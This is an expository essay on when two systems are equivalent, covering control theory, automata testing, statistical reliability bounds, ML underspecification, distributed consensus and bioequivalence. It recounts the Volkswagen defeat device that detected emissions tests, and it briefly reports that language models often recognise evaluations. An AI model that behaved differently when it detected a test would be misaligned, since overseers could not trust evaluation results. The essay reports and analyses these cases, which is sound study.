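Engineers often summarise a linear system by its transfer function, which gives the ratio of output to input for a system that starts from rest. They find it with the Laplace transform, which replaces a rate of change with multiplication by a variable s. The equation for x₁ becomes sY = −Y + U, so

Y/U = 1/(s + 1)

Both systems have this transfer function. If they start with the same x₁, they produce the same output for every input, whatever the value of x₂. In automata theory, states that differ only in x₂ are equivalent, and merging them turns the two-variable system into the one-variable system.

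But x₂ grows at a rate proportional to its size. If it starts at x₂(0), its value at time t is x₂(0)eᵗ. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, a disturbance of one thousandth grows to about 22 after ten units of time. x₂ stays at zero only if it starts at exactly zero and nothing disturbs it.

A system is internally stable if all its internal variables return to zero once the input stops, wherever they start. It is externally stable if, starting from rest, its output stays within limits whenever its input does. Both systems are externally stable, but only the one-variable system is internally stable, so internal stability is not an invariant property.

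In a real device, the growth would eventually matter. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, called such cases hidden instabilities and warned that a large hidden variable could damage the equipment or activate connections that the linear equations neglected. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gave the example of an analog computer, which represents variables by physical quantities such as voltages. Noise disturbs an unstable hidden part, and the disturbance grows unnoticed until the computer exceeds its linear range and stops working. The equations and the real device are then no longer equivalent, just as Ashby's circuit stops predicting the wheel once the spring deforms.

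### What inputs can affect and outputs can show

Kalman used two conditions to describe which parts of a linear system are hidden. A system is **controllable** if a suitable input can take it from any internal state to any other in a finite time. It is **observable** if any two different internal states eventually produce different outputs under the same input. The two-variable system is neither controllable nor observable because of x₂.

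Checking the variables one at a time isn't enough. Suppose x₁′ = −x₁ + u and x₂′ = −x₂ + u. The input affects both variables, but it affects them equally, so their difference obeys

(x₁ − x₂)′ = −(x₁ − x₂)

and no input can change how that difference fades. An engineer could control either variable but not both independently.

Kalman also described a circuit with a coil and a capacitor whose values are matched so that, if it starts with no stored energy, it draws the same current as a one-ohm resistor, even when the voltage changes. Under a steady five volts, the capacitor charges and a magnetic field builds up in the coil, whereas the resistor stores no energy.

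The circuit's hidden variables are combinations of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge. With suitable units, the input changes their sum but the sum never affects the current. Their difference does affect the current, but no input can change how it fades. Kalman showed that every linear system divides at any given moment into up to four parts of this kind:

| Part | Can the input affect it? | Can it affect the output? | Example |
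|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | flux plus charge in the resistor-like circuit |
| B | Yes | Yes | x₁ in the one-variable system |
| C | No | No | x₂ in the two-variable system |
| D | No | Yes | flux minus charge in the resistor-like circuit |

The variables can be chosen in several ways, but the number in each part is always the same. Kalman proved that a system's response from rest depends only on part B and determines that part uniquely, apart from the choice of coordinates. Part B is also the smallest linear system with that response, so it corresponds to the minimal machine. Kalman compared his result with Moore's theorem of 1956 and concluded that both concern the same abstract facts in different mathematical settings. The machine states that no input can reach correspond to the uncontrollable parts of a linear system, and those that no experiment can tell apart correspond to the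 unobservable parts.

What is observable depends on the interface, including how often someone takes a reading. If a camera photographs a pendulum once per full swing, the pendulum appears still. Kalman noted that a system may be controllable and observable in continuous time but lose these properties when a digital computer samples it at certain intervals. Sampling at a different rate can restore them.

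### When external stability is enough

If a linear system has fixed coefficients and is both controllable and observable, external stability implies internal stability. Such a system lies entirely in part B, so every way its variables can grow or decay appears in the transfer function. In the one-variable system, the denominator s + 1 corresponds to decay as e⁻ᵗ, and there is no other variable that could grow.

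A weaker condition is sufficient, namely that any hidden parts of the system decay by themselves. Engineers call a system stabilizable if every part the input cannot affect decays, and detectable if every part that cannot be seen in the output decays. Chen's *Controllable and Observable Subspaces Kalman Canonical Decomposition* introduces both conditions alongside Kalman's division. If x₂′ = x₂ became x₂′ = −x₂ in the two-variable system, the system would be internally stable, although x₂ would still be hidden.

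Behaviour alone cannot establish either condition, since the one-variable system and the original two-variable system behave identically and only one of them meets it. But an engineer may need to know very little about the inside. If a blueprint shows that a system with the transfer function 1/(s + 1) has only one internal variable, the system has no hidden variable. By the same reasoning, Kalman recommended using as few integrators (the components that hold the variables) as possible when programming an analog computer to reproduce a given response.

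Routine algebra can also conceal an instability. In another of Kalman's examples, the transfer function is

(s − 2) / [(s + 1)(s − 2)(s + 3)]

and cancelling s − 2 leaves 1/[(s + 1)(s + 3)], which looks stable. The cancelled factor corresponds to growth as e²ᵗ, by a factor of about 485 million in ten units of time. This is worse than the case of x₂, because Kalman's system is controllable, so an ordinary input can start the growth even if every variable begins at exactly zero. Gilbert blamed numerous inaccurate stability analyses on engineers' failure to account for everything that a system's variables could do.

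The requirement of fixed coefficients matters too. Kalman proved that if two controllable and observable systems have fixed coefficients and the same response, a fixed change of coordinates turns one into the other, and this preserves stability. When coefficients may vary with time, he warned, a stable system and an unstable one can have the same response. To see how, take the one-variable system and describe it with z = e²ᵗx₁ instead of x₁. The equations become

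z′ = z + e²ᵗu, y = e⁻²ᵗz

An engineer could build a machine in which z is a real voltage. This voltage would be the machine's only internal variable. The input could control it, the output would reveal it, and the output would always match that of the one-variable system. After the input stopped, the voltage would normally keep growing as eᵗ, but the output would fade because the factor e⁻²ᵗ shrinks faster than the voltage grows.

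## How much testing shows that two systems behave alike

A tester can record only a finite part of a system's behaviour. The toggle box and the table box produce the same record for runs of up to twenty inputs. To conclude that two boxes are equivalent, and so have the same minimal machine, the tester needs to know something besides the record.

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward F. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. If the longest run in the experiment has L inputs, one such machine copies the original for L inputs and then does something else. The table box is an example for L = 20. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) states that engineers who compare a model with a sealed device face the same limit, because in general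 no set of tests will catch every machine that differs from the model.

But the copying machine needs enough states to count to L, so if the tester knows the maximum number of states the unknown machine can have, a finite set of tests is enough to show whether the two systems behave alike.

### A limit on the number of states

Suppose one machine has n₁ states and the other has n₂. We can pool the states and apply the splitting procedure that finds the minimal machine, starting with groups that share the same present output. If there are at least two different outputs, there are at least two groups at the start. Each further round uses runs one input longer and adds at least one group, until the splitting stops. There can never be more groups than states, so the splitting must stop by the time the runs are n₁ + n₂ − 2 inputs long. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the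 machines are equivalent.

The toggle box has two states, and the table box has 41 after merging. Since 2 + 41 − 2 = 41, two machines of these sizes that agree on every string of 41 inputs agree on strings of every length. The shortest strings that separate these two boxes have 21 inputs.

Strings of 41 symbols are short, but there are about 2.2 trillion of them, and testing them all at one per second would take about 70,000 years. Testing would soon expose the table box, because it gives a wrong reading at the twenty-first symbol in half of all strings. It is harder to rule out every other faulty box with 41 states.

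### Combination locks

A keypad has a light that comes on when someone presses reset and then enters the right four-digit code. A wrong digit jams the keypad until the next reset. This keypad has six states, one for each number of correct digits from zero to four and one for being jammed. A broken keypad whose light never comes on has one state.

The formula gives 6 + 1 − 2 = 5, so runs of five digits are enough to tell the two keypads apart. Four are in fact enough, but there are 10,000 four-digit codes and only one turns on the light. Someone who has tried 9,999 codes without success still can't tell whether the keypad is broken. Making the code one digit longer adds only one state to the keypad but gives the tester ten times as many codes to try.

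The tester also needs the reset button, because without it one wrong digit would jam the working keypad forever, and after that nobody could tell it from the broken one. Moore avoided this problem by also considering experiments on several copies of a machine, all starting in the same state.

A parity box can contain a lock of this kind. With 41 states, it can report parity correctly after every history except one string of 38 symbols. It needs 38 states to follow the string from its start up to the last symbol, one state to give the wrong reading, and two ordinary parity states for everything else. A tester who doesn't know the string might have to try all 275 billion strings of that length.

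### The W-method

Moore described thought experiments and wasn't looking for a practical procedure, as *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun S. Chow independently found a practical procedure, the W-method, that engineers still use. It uses a known machine, the specification, to produce a list of tests for an unknown box.

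*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the ingredients with a machine that reads the letters a and b and accepts a string if its second-to-last letter is a. We can give the machine a dial that shows "yes" or "no". The machine has four states because it must track whether each of the last two letters was an a.

The tester needs some strings that lead to every state and others that tell the states apart. The empty string, a, aa and ab lead to the four states. To tell them apart, it is enough to read the dial, enter one more a and read it again. The four states give the pairs no–no, no–yes, yes–yes and yes–no. Each test consists of a string that leads to a state, at most one arbitrary letter, and then the check. Many of these tests are the beginnings of longer ones, so if the tester reads the dial after every letter, five runs cover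 them all:

| Run | Dial at the start and after each letter |
|---|---|
| ba | no, no, no |
| aaaa | no, no, yes, yes, yes |
| aaba | no, no, yes, yes, no |
| abaa | no, no, yes, no, yes |
| abba | no, no, yes, no, no |

Suppose a sealed box gives these readings and has at most four states. The empty string, a, aa and ab must lead to four different states, because they gave four different pairs of readings. These are therefore all the box's states, and a pair of readings identifies each one. The runs also show where each letter leads from each state. After abb, for example, the dial reads "no", and after one more a it still reads "no", so abb must have returned the box to its starting state. The tester can fill in the whole table of transitions this way and then predict the reading after a string of any length.

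If the box may have more states than the specification, the tester has to insert one more arbitrary letter in the middle for each extra state. With a two-letter alphabet, each extra state doubles the number of runs. The five runs become ten for one extra state, 5,120 for ten, and more than five million for twenty.

The toggle box needs even fewer tests, since its dial already separates its two states. If an unknown box has at most two states, the runs 0, 10 and 11 are enough to prove it equivalent to the toggle box. If it may have as many as 41 states, the W-method requires about 1.65 trillion runs.

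In general, let the specification have n states and q possible inputs, and let the box have at most m states. According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), the total length of the tests in the worst case grows in proportion to

n³ · q^(m − n + 1)

So testing is manageable with a large specification but not with a large gap between n and m. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the box and calls the exponential growth in testing unavoidable. The parity box shows why, since any method guaranteed to find its fault would have to try every string that could be the hidden one.

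The limit m has to come from outside the tests. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow (1978) was checking whether a software design was correct, so his unknown machine was the correct design. He said that its number of states was a matter for human judgment. His main example was a program that prints the comments in a text, meaning anything between /* and */. The design had four states, and he guessed that a correct one wouldn't need more. If such a guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and guessing too low is easy because one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of extra states.

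The method still improved on the common practice of writing tests that used every transition at least once. Such tests detect every wrong output. But Chow showed that they can miss a transition that gives the right output but leads to the wrong state, because the mistake affects only later outputs. He also reported applying his method by hand to three real systems, in computer graphics, process control and telephone switching.

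### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a similar difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57 and 5 otherwise. All his past answers fit both functions, but if he meant quus, he should have answered 5.

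So far this resembles the problem of the table box, which could be described as computing "quarity", which is parity for up to twenty symbols and "even" after that. It also resembles the ordinary problem of induction, that past observations don't guarantee what will happen next. But in the problem of induction there is a fact about what will happen, which the observer doesn't know yet. Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no fact about which function the person meant. He argues that even if we knew everything about the person's past behaviour and everything that had ever gone through the person's mind, none of it would determine which function was meant.

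The obvious reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 if asked. Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that a person would die before finishing the sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition, but his dispositions fit some other function. Kripke also rejected appeals to the simplicity of addition, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if some fact makes one of them true.

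Whether or not the sceptic is right about people, his argument shows that even a device's complete behaviour doesn't settle whether it is working correctly. Suppose two manufacturers build identical table boxes. One wanted a parity counter but ran out of memory. The other wanted a device that reports parity for twenty symbols and then always reads "even", perhaps as part of a game. The first box malfunctions at the twenty-first symbol, while the second works as intended. No test can tell which is which, even with a limit on the number of states. Kripke similarly argued that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended.

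### Random tests and the rule of three

Most large systems have far too many possible states for the W-method. Testers can instead estimate how often two systems disagree. In each trial, they give both systems the same randomly chosen input sequence and count any difference in the outputs as a failure. The same mathematics applies to a single system if a failure means a wrong answer.

Let p be the probability of failure in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of N trials without a failure is

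(1 − p)ᴺ

To find the 95% upper bound on p after N clean trials, set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

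A million clean trials would thus put an upper bound of three per million on the rate at which two boxes disagree, but they wouldn't show that the boxes are equivalent. If a tester fed random strings of 38 symbols to the parity box with the hidden fault, only one trial in 275 billion would reveal the fault.

Some uses require much lower failure rates than tests can establish. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. To show by the rule of three that a system fails less than once per billion hours, someone would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli's own example was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated how long a tester would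 have to wait, on average, for just one failure:

| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that such systems usually cost too much to make more than ten copies. Running the tests faster than real time would help with a system that receives one input a day, but a flight control system typically receives ten or more per second.

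Testers might instead try to extrapolate. A program's failure rate falls as programmers find and remove bugs, so a curve fitted to the early failures might predict the later ones. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

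Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers working separately may find the same parts of a problem difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

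The programs in that experiment failed often enough to study, but with better programs, joint failures become too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If the real figure is once in ten million hours, joint failures are a thousand times as frequent as calculated, yet a century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of producing even one.

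Bev Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are fairly modest. A program might still be perfect, and a mathematical proof based on its text might even show that it is, but no feasible number of tests could.

### When the tests differ from use

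The rule of three also assumes that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in use. Butler and Finelli described the traditional approach as running a system under "actual operating conditions". If the test conditions differ, the bound applies only to them. The parity box with the hidden string is nearly perfect on random inputs, but someone who knew the string and entered nothing else would always get a wrong reading.

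Volkswagen's diesel cars were a real case of this. American regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit. The accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

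Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed this. After a thousand passes, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which would have been correct for cars on rollers. But the test procedure kept one of the car's inputs, the steering wheel, still. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory.

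AI models can sometimes recognise tests too. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models often told records of evaluations apart from records of ordinary use.

### Equal scores in machine learning

Two systems can also match on tests and differ in use without anyone intending it. Developers usually train a machine-learning model on some of their data and test it on the rest, called held-out data. Both come from the same source, so a good score shows that the model works on more data of that kind. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter elsewhere.

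They used the early stages of an epidemic as an illustration. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the infection rate (new infections per infected person) minus the recovery rate. If the infection rate is 0.2 per day and the recovery rate is 0.1, cases grow by about 10% a day. They grow just as fast if the rates are 0.6 and 0.5, so early case counts don't show which version is correct. But in the first version about 15% of the population is infected at the peak and about 80% catch the disease in the end, compared with about 1.5% and 31% in the second.

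D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in models for recognising images, diagnosing eye and skin diseases, and processing language. They trained several copies of each model, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. The copies scored almost the same on held-out data, but their scores varied much more on "stress tests", such as pixelated photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

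In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in some of their starting values and in the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

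Two models can also get the same score on a test while behaving very differently on it. If each gets 84% of the answers right, they could make their mistakes on entirely different questions, so that one is right and the other wrong on 32% of the questions. Comparing the models answer by answer would reveal this, but wouldn't show what either does with unfamiliar kinds of input.

More recent models have similar problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict orbits well. When they trained it further on related tasks, such as calculating the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. Newton's laws also predict orbits well, so someone who looked only at the model's orbit predictions might have concluded that it had learned those laws.

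## What an observer can conclude when two systems are indistinguishable or nearly so

When nobody can tell two systems apart, an observer has to give the same answer about whether each has a given property. But one system may still have the property while the other lacks it. For example, a shopkeeper has to treat a perfect forgery like a genuine banknote, even though only one of them is real money.

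### One verdict for both systems

Suppose an observer must decide whether a system has property P using only what he observes. If systems A and B produce the same observations, any rule he uses will give the same answer for both. If A has P and B lacks it, that answer will be wrong for one of them.

Guessing at random doesn't help either. Suppose the rule answers "yes" with probability r. This probability is the same for both systems, so the rule is wrong about A with probability 1 − r and wrong about B with probability r. These error probabilities add up to 1, so the observer can make mistakes about A less likely only by making mistakes about B more likely.

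Which mistake to risk depends on how much harm each would do. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the example of a bank whose cash machines must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If a machine loses its connection to the bank, it must refuse even Alice, who has plenty of money. It cannot distinguish her from a customer with an empty account, so any rule that paid her would pay that customer too.

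Moses generalizes this into the principle that if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that it holds before acting. An agent knows a fact, in this sense, if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the agent would have the same information, so knowing doesn't require a mind. Moses also applies the principle to courts. If a legal system must never jail anyone for somebody else's crime, its judges may convict only when they know who did it, because judges who convict on weaker evidence will sometimes jail the wrong person.

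### Crashed or slow?

Computers on a network face this problem whenever a partner stops answering, because until a message arrives they can't tell whether the partner has crashed or is only slow. *Failure detectors*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, points out that the behaviour of a deterministic program with no clock can depend only on the messages it has received. The program will therefore do the same thing in both cases. It may wait forever for a partner that has crashed, or go ahead alone and contradict one that is still working.

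In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of computers that must all agree on 0 or 1, for example on whether to discard a database transaction or record it. Each computer starts with a vote. Every message arrives eventually, but it can take any length of time, and at most one computer may crash, so the others can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one. They proved that any deterministic program that never lets the computers disagree, and can produce either outcome, might run forever without reaching a decision.

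The proof begins by showing that the votes can't always settle the outcome in advance. Suppose they did for a group of three computers, with three votes for 0 leading to 0 and three votes for 1 leading to 1. Changing the votes one at a time gives 000, 100, 110 and 111, and the outcome has to switch somewhere, say between 100 and 110. Those two cases differ only in the second computer's vote. If that computer crashes before it sends anything, the other two receive the same messages in both cases and must reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption that the votes settled the outcome.

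Fischer and colleagues then showed that unlucky delays can keep the outcome open forever. In outline, only a step by one particular computer could settle the outcome. If that computer went silent at the crucial moment, the others would have to decide without knowing which step it had taken. So messages can always arrive in an order that leaves both outcomes possible. The proof needs only the possibility of a crash, and no computer actually crashes in the endless run it constructs.

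Real networks do reach agreement, and Fischer and colleagues said that their theorem didn't rule this out. The theorem assumes that the computers have no clocks and that delays have no limit. In practice, programmers use time-outs. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes a scheme in which every computer regularly sends the others a message to show that it is running. If no message arrives from one of them for too long, the others list it as a suspect. If a message from it arrives later, they take it off the list and allow it more time in future.

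A time-out is still a guess and will sometimes be wrong. But Chandra and Toueg proved that the computers can reach agreement even if the guesses go on being wrong forever, as long as three conditions hold. Most of the computers must keep working. Each crashed computer must eventually be suspected permanently by at least one working computer. And there must be at least one working computer that the others eventually stop suspecting. If the guesses are worse than that, the computers may never decide, but the algorithm ensures that they never make conflicting decisions.

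### Knowing which is which

Two observers can see the same thing and be right to draw different conclusions. In another of Moses's examples, four computers in a row each hold a number, and the first has to print the largest of the four. The first computer holds 75, and the second reports holding 100. If the third might hold 150, the first computer can't print anything yet. But if it knows that no number is higher than 100, it can print 100 at once.

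With the right background knowledge, the absence of a message can be informative. Suppose each message takes one tick of a clock, all the computers start together, and each passes a number along only if it is larger than any it has sent before. A number from the far end of the row takes three ticks to reach the first computer. If the first computer has all this information and has received no number above 100 after three ticks, it can infer that 100 is the largest.

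The same applies to systems that behave identically. Suppose a warehouse holds 90 toggle boxes and 10 tally boxes, and a customer receives one at random. Bayes' rule says how observations should change the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observations if toggle) / P(observations if tally)

The two kinds of box behave in the same way, so the fraction is always 1, and the odds stay at nine to one even after the customer has taken a million readings. But a worker who watched a colleague pack a tally box can be certain that it is one. The customer and the worker are both justified in their different beliefs about the same box. Similarly, someone who saw the lightning strike in Davidson's swamp could reasonably believe things about Swampman that Davidson's friends would not.

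An observer must treat two identically behaving systems alike only if he has no other information that distinguishes them. Such information can go out of date. If someone swaps two of these systems overnight without the observer knowing, he will be wrong about which is which, and no reading will reveal the error.

### Measuring how nearly two systems match

Many systems match only approximately. If their outputs are random, statisticians often measure the mismatch by the **total variation distance**, d. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any event:

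d = the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)| for any event E

For example, a fair die shows a six with probability 1/6. A loaded die shows a six with probability 1/4 and each other number with probability 3/20. The event on which they differ most is "six", so d = 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Adding up the absolute differences for all six numbers and halving the total gives the same answer.

Now suppose someone picks one of the dice by tossing a fair coin, rolls it once, and asks an observer which it was. The observer chooses some set of results, E, for which he will answer "loaded". If P stands for the loaded die and Q for the fair one, he is right with probability

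½P(E) + ½(1 − Q(E)) = ½ + ½(P(E) − Q(E))

The best choice of E makes the last bracket equal to d, so the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2. For the dice this is 13/24, or about 54%. If d is 0, the observer can do no better than toss a coin, and if d is 1, he can always be right. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to work out how many samples a tester needs. The formula assumes that the two systems are equally likely. An observer who knows that 99% of the dice are fair can be right 99% of the time by always answering "fair".

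If d is small, conclusions about A's behavior hold approximately for B. For example, if A fails in 1% of trials and d is 0.001, B fails in at most 1.1%. The same limit on the difference applies to the results of anything people or machines later do with the outputs, because applying the same procedure to both can't increase d, as *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) notes. But a small difference in probability can matter if the stakes are high. If one outcome would cost $10 million and the others nothing, a d of 0.001 means the expected losses from A and B could differ by as much as $10,000 per trial.

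For systems that take inputs, d has to cover the worst input a tester could choose. The parity box with a hidden fault differs from a correct box on only one of the 275 billion possible strings of 38 symbols. The distance between the boxes is tiny if the tester picks a string at random, but it is 1 if the tester picks that string.

### Many trials

An observer who sees more trials can usually guess better. For q independent trials, the distance between the two complete sets of results is at most qd, because replacing one of A's results with one of B's moves the distribution by at most d, and it takes q replacements to turn A's set into B's. If d is 0.001 and an observer sees 100 trials, the distance is at most 0.1 and his best guess is right at most 55% of the time.

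How close he gets to 55% depends on the systems. Take two pairs of coins, each with d = 0.001 for a single toss:

| Chances of heads | Best guess after 100 tosses | Tosses needed to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50.1% | 50.4% | about 2.7 million |
| 0% and 0.1% | 54.8% | about 2,300 |

With the second pair, a single head is enough to tell the coins apart, just as a single failure is enough in the rule of three. With the first pair, the observer has to count heads and hope that the small surplus exceeds chance variation. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of tosses and chance variation grows with the square root of that number, so the ratio of surplus to variation grows only with the square root.

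These pairs are close to the two extremes. In *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, Kontorovich (2024) calls the upper bound of qd trivial and proves that the distance after q trials is at least √q · d, up to a constant factor and until the distance gets close to 1. Someone who knows only d and q therefore can't say exactly how easy the systems will be to tell apart.

### "Nearly alike" is not transitive

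If A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C, but the same isn't true of near-sameness. Suppose there is a row of 1,001 coins. The first never lands heads, the second lands heads with probability 0.001, the third with probability 0.002, and so on to the last, which always lands heads. The distance between neighbours is only 0.001, so even after 100 tosses an observer could do little better than guess which of two neighbours he had, although one toss is enough to tell the first coin from the last.

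In a row of systems, the distance between the first and last is at most the sum of the distances between neighbors. This is the triangle inequality, which *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) uses for total variation distance. If each system is nearly indistinguishable from the next, the first and last must therefore be close when the row is short, but they can be very different after a thousand steps.

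This causes a problem for the valid form of transfer. Suppose we call two systems nearly alike if d is at most 0.001, and we want a yes-or-no property that nearly alike systems always share. "Lands heads more than half the time" fails, because the coin with probability 0.501 has this property and the coin with probability 0.5 does not. Any other property of the probabilities fails in the same way if some system A has it and some system B lacks it. We can build a row of machines in which the first always behaves like A, each later one behaves like B one more time in a thousand, and the last always behaves like B. Neighbours in the row are nearly alike, but somewhere one of them has the property and the next does not.

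Two nearly indistinguishable systems are guaranteed to agree only on properties that every system has or that none has. However, a claim about one system does carry over to the other if it allows a margin for the difference between them. For example, if two coins' chances of landing heads differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and one lands heads at least 60% of the time, the other does so at least 59.9% of the time.

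### Tests that nobody could carry out

Total variation distance accounts for every possible test, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptographers usually care only about tests that someone could carry out, and all of these can fail to distinguish two systems that are very far apart in total variation distance.

Suppose one box tosses a fair coin a million times and prints the results as 0s and 1s. A second box, a pseudorandom generator, tosses a fair coin only 128 times and feeds the resulting string of bits, called the seed, into a fixed calculation that stretches it to a million bits.

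The generator can print at most 2¹²⁸ strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The coin box can print any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the probability that it prints one of the generator's is at most 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁸⁷². The total variation distance between the boxes is therefore almost 1. A tester with unlimited time could run the generator's calculation on every seed and check whether any seed produces the observed string. But even at a billion billion seeds per second, this would take about 11 trillion years.

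Two systems are **computationally indistinguishable** if every feasible test T gives the answer "yes" with almost the same probability for both:

|P(T says yes to A) − P(T says yes to B)| ≤ ε

Here ε is a very small number. In the theory, a feasible test is one that runs in polynomial time, and ε must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the seed's length. If we allowed every test, the smallest ε that worked would be the total variation distance.

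The probability of passing any feasible test differs by at most ε between the coin box and a good generator. Suppose an engineer simulates a queue at a bank with bits from the coin box, and the estimated waiting time is accurate in 99% of runs. With bits from the generator, the estimate must be accurate in at least 99% − ε of runs. Otherwise, running the simulation and checking its answer would be a feasible test that distinguishes the boxes.

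Two indistinguishable systems can produce different amounts of randomness. The coin box produces a million random bits and the generator at most 128. Someone who knows the seed can predict every bit the generator will print, but nobody can predict the coin. Testers may know the generator's program, but the seed has to stay secret. It also has to be fresh each time, because reusing a seed would produce the same million bits again, which anyone could notice.

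Nobody has proved that there are generators whose output no feasible test can tell from random bits. A proof would also solve a major open problem in mathematics by showing that P (the problems computers can solve in polynomial time) differs from NP (the problems whose solutions they can check in polynomial time). Cryptographers trust particular generators because many people have tried and failed to tell their output from random bits. That is good evidence, but someone could still find a feasible test that works.

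### Generic drugs and the 80–125% rule

Drug regulators have to decide when two products are similar enough for patients to switch between them. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand, and its maker has to show that the body absorbs it in much the same way. Volunteers take each product at different times, and researchers measure the concentration of the drug in their blood. They then compare the two products' total exposure (the area under the curve of concentration over time) and peak concentration.

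For each measure, researchers calculate the ratio of generic to brand and a 90% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the study. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. Because 80% is one divided by 125%, the result is the same whichever product is the numerator. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so a generic whose true ratio was exactly 80% would have only about a 5% chance of passing.

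Approving a generic whenever a study finds no statistically significant difference would reward bad studies. Suppose a study of a few volunteers gives a ratio of 95% with an interval from 70% to 129%. The interval includes 100%, so the difference isn't significant, but the study hasn't ruled out a 30% shortfall. A much larger study might give the same ratio with an interval from 92% to 98%, which would show that the difference is real but small enough to accept.

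Failing to show that two systems are equivalent does not show that they differ. *Comparison of bioavailability between the most available generic tablet formulation containing artemether and lumefantrine* compared Artefan, a generic malaria drug sold in Tanzania, with the brand-name product. The ratios for Artefan were within the accepted range, but the confidence intervals did not meet the requirement for bioequivalence. The researchers concluded that the products were "bioinequivalent", although they expected them to work about equally well. Their results support only the weaker conclusion that the study did not demonstrate equivalence.

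*Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* distinguishes failing to show that two products are equivalent from showing that they are not. It compared three generics of each of 14 drugs with the brand. All 42 generics met the bioequivalence rule for total exposure, but four narrowly missed it for peak concentration. When the researchers corrected for making three comparisons per drug, a few more confidence intervals extended beyond the limits, but none showed that a generic was outside them.

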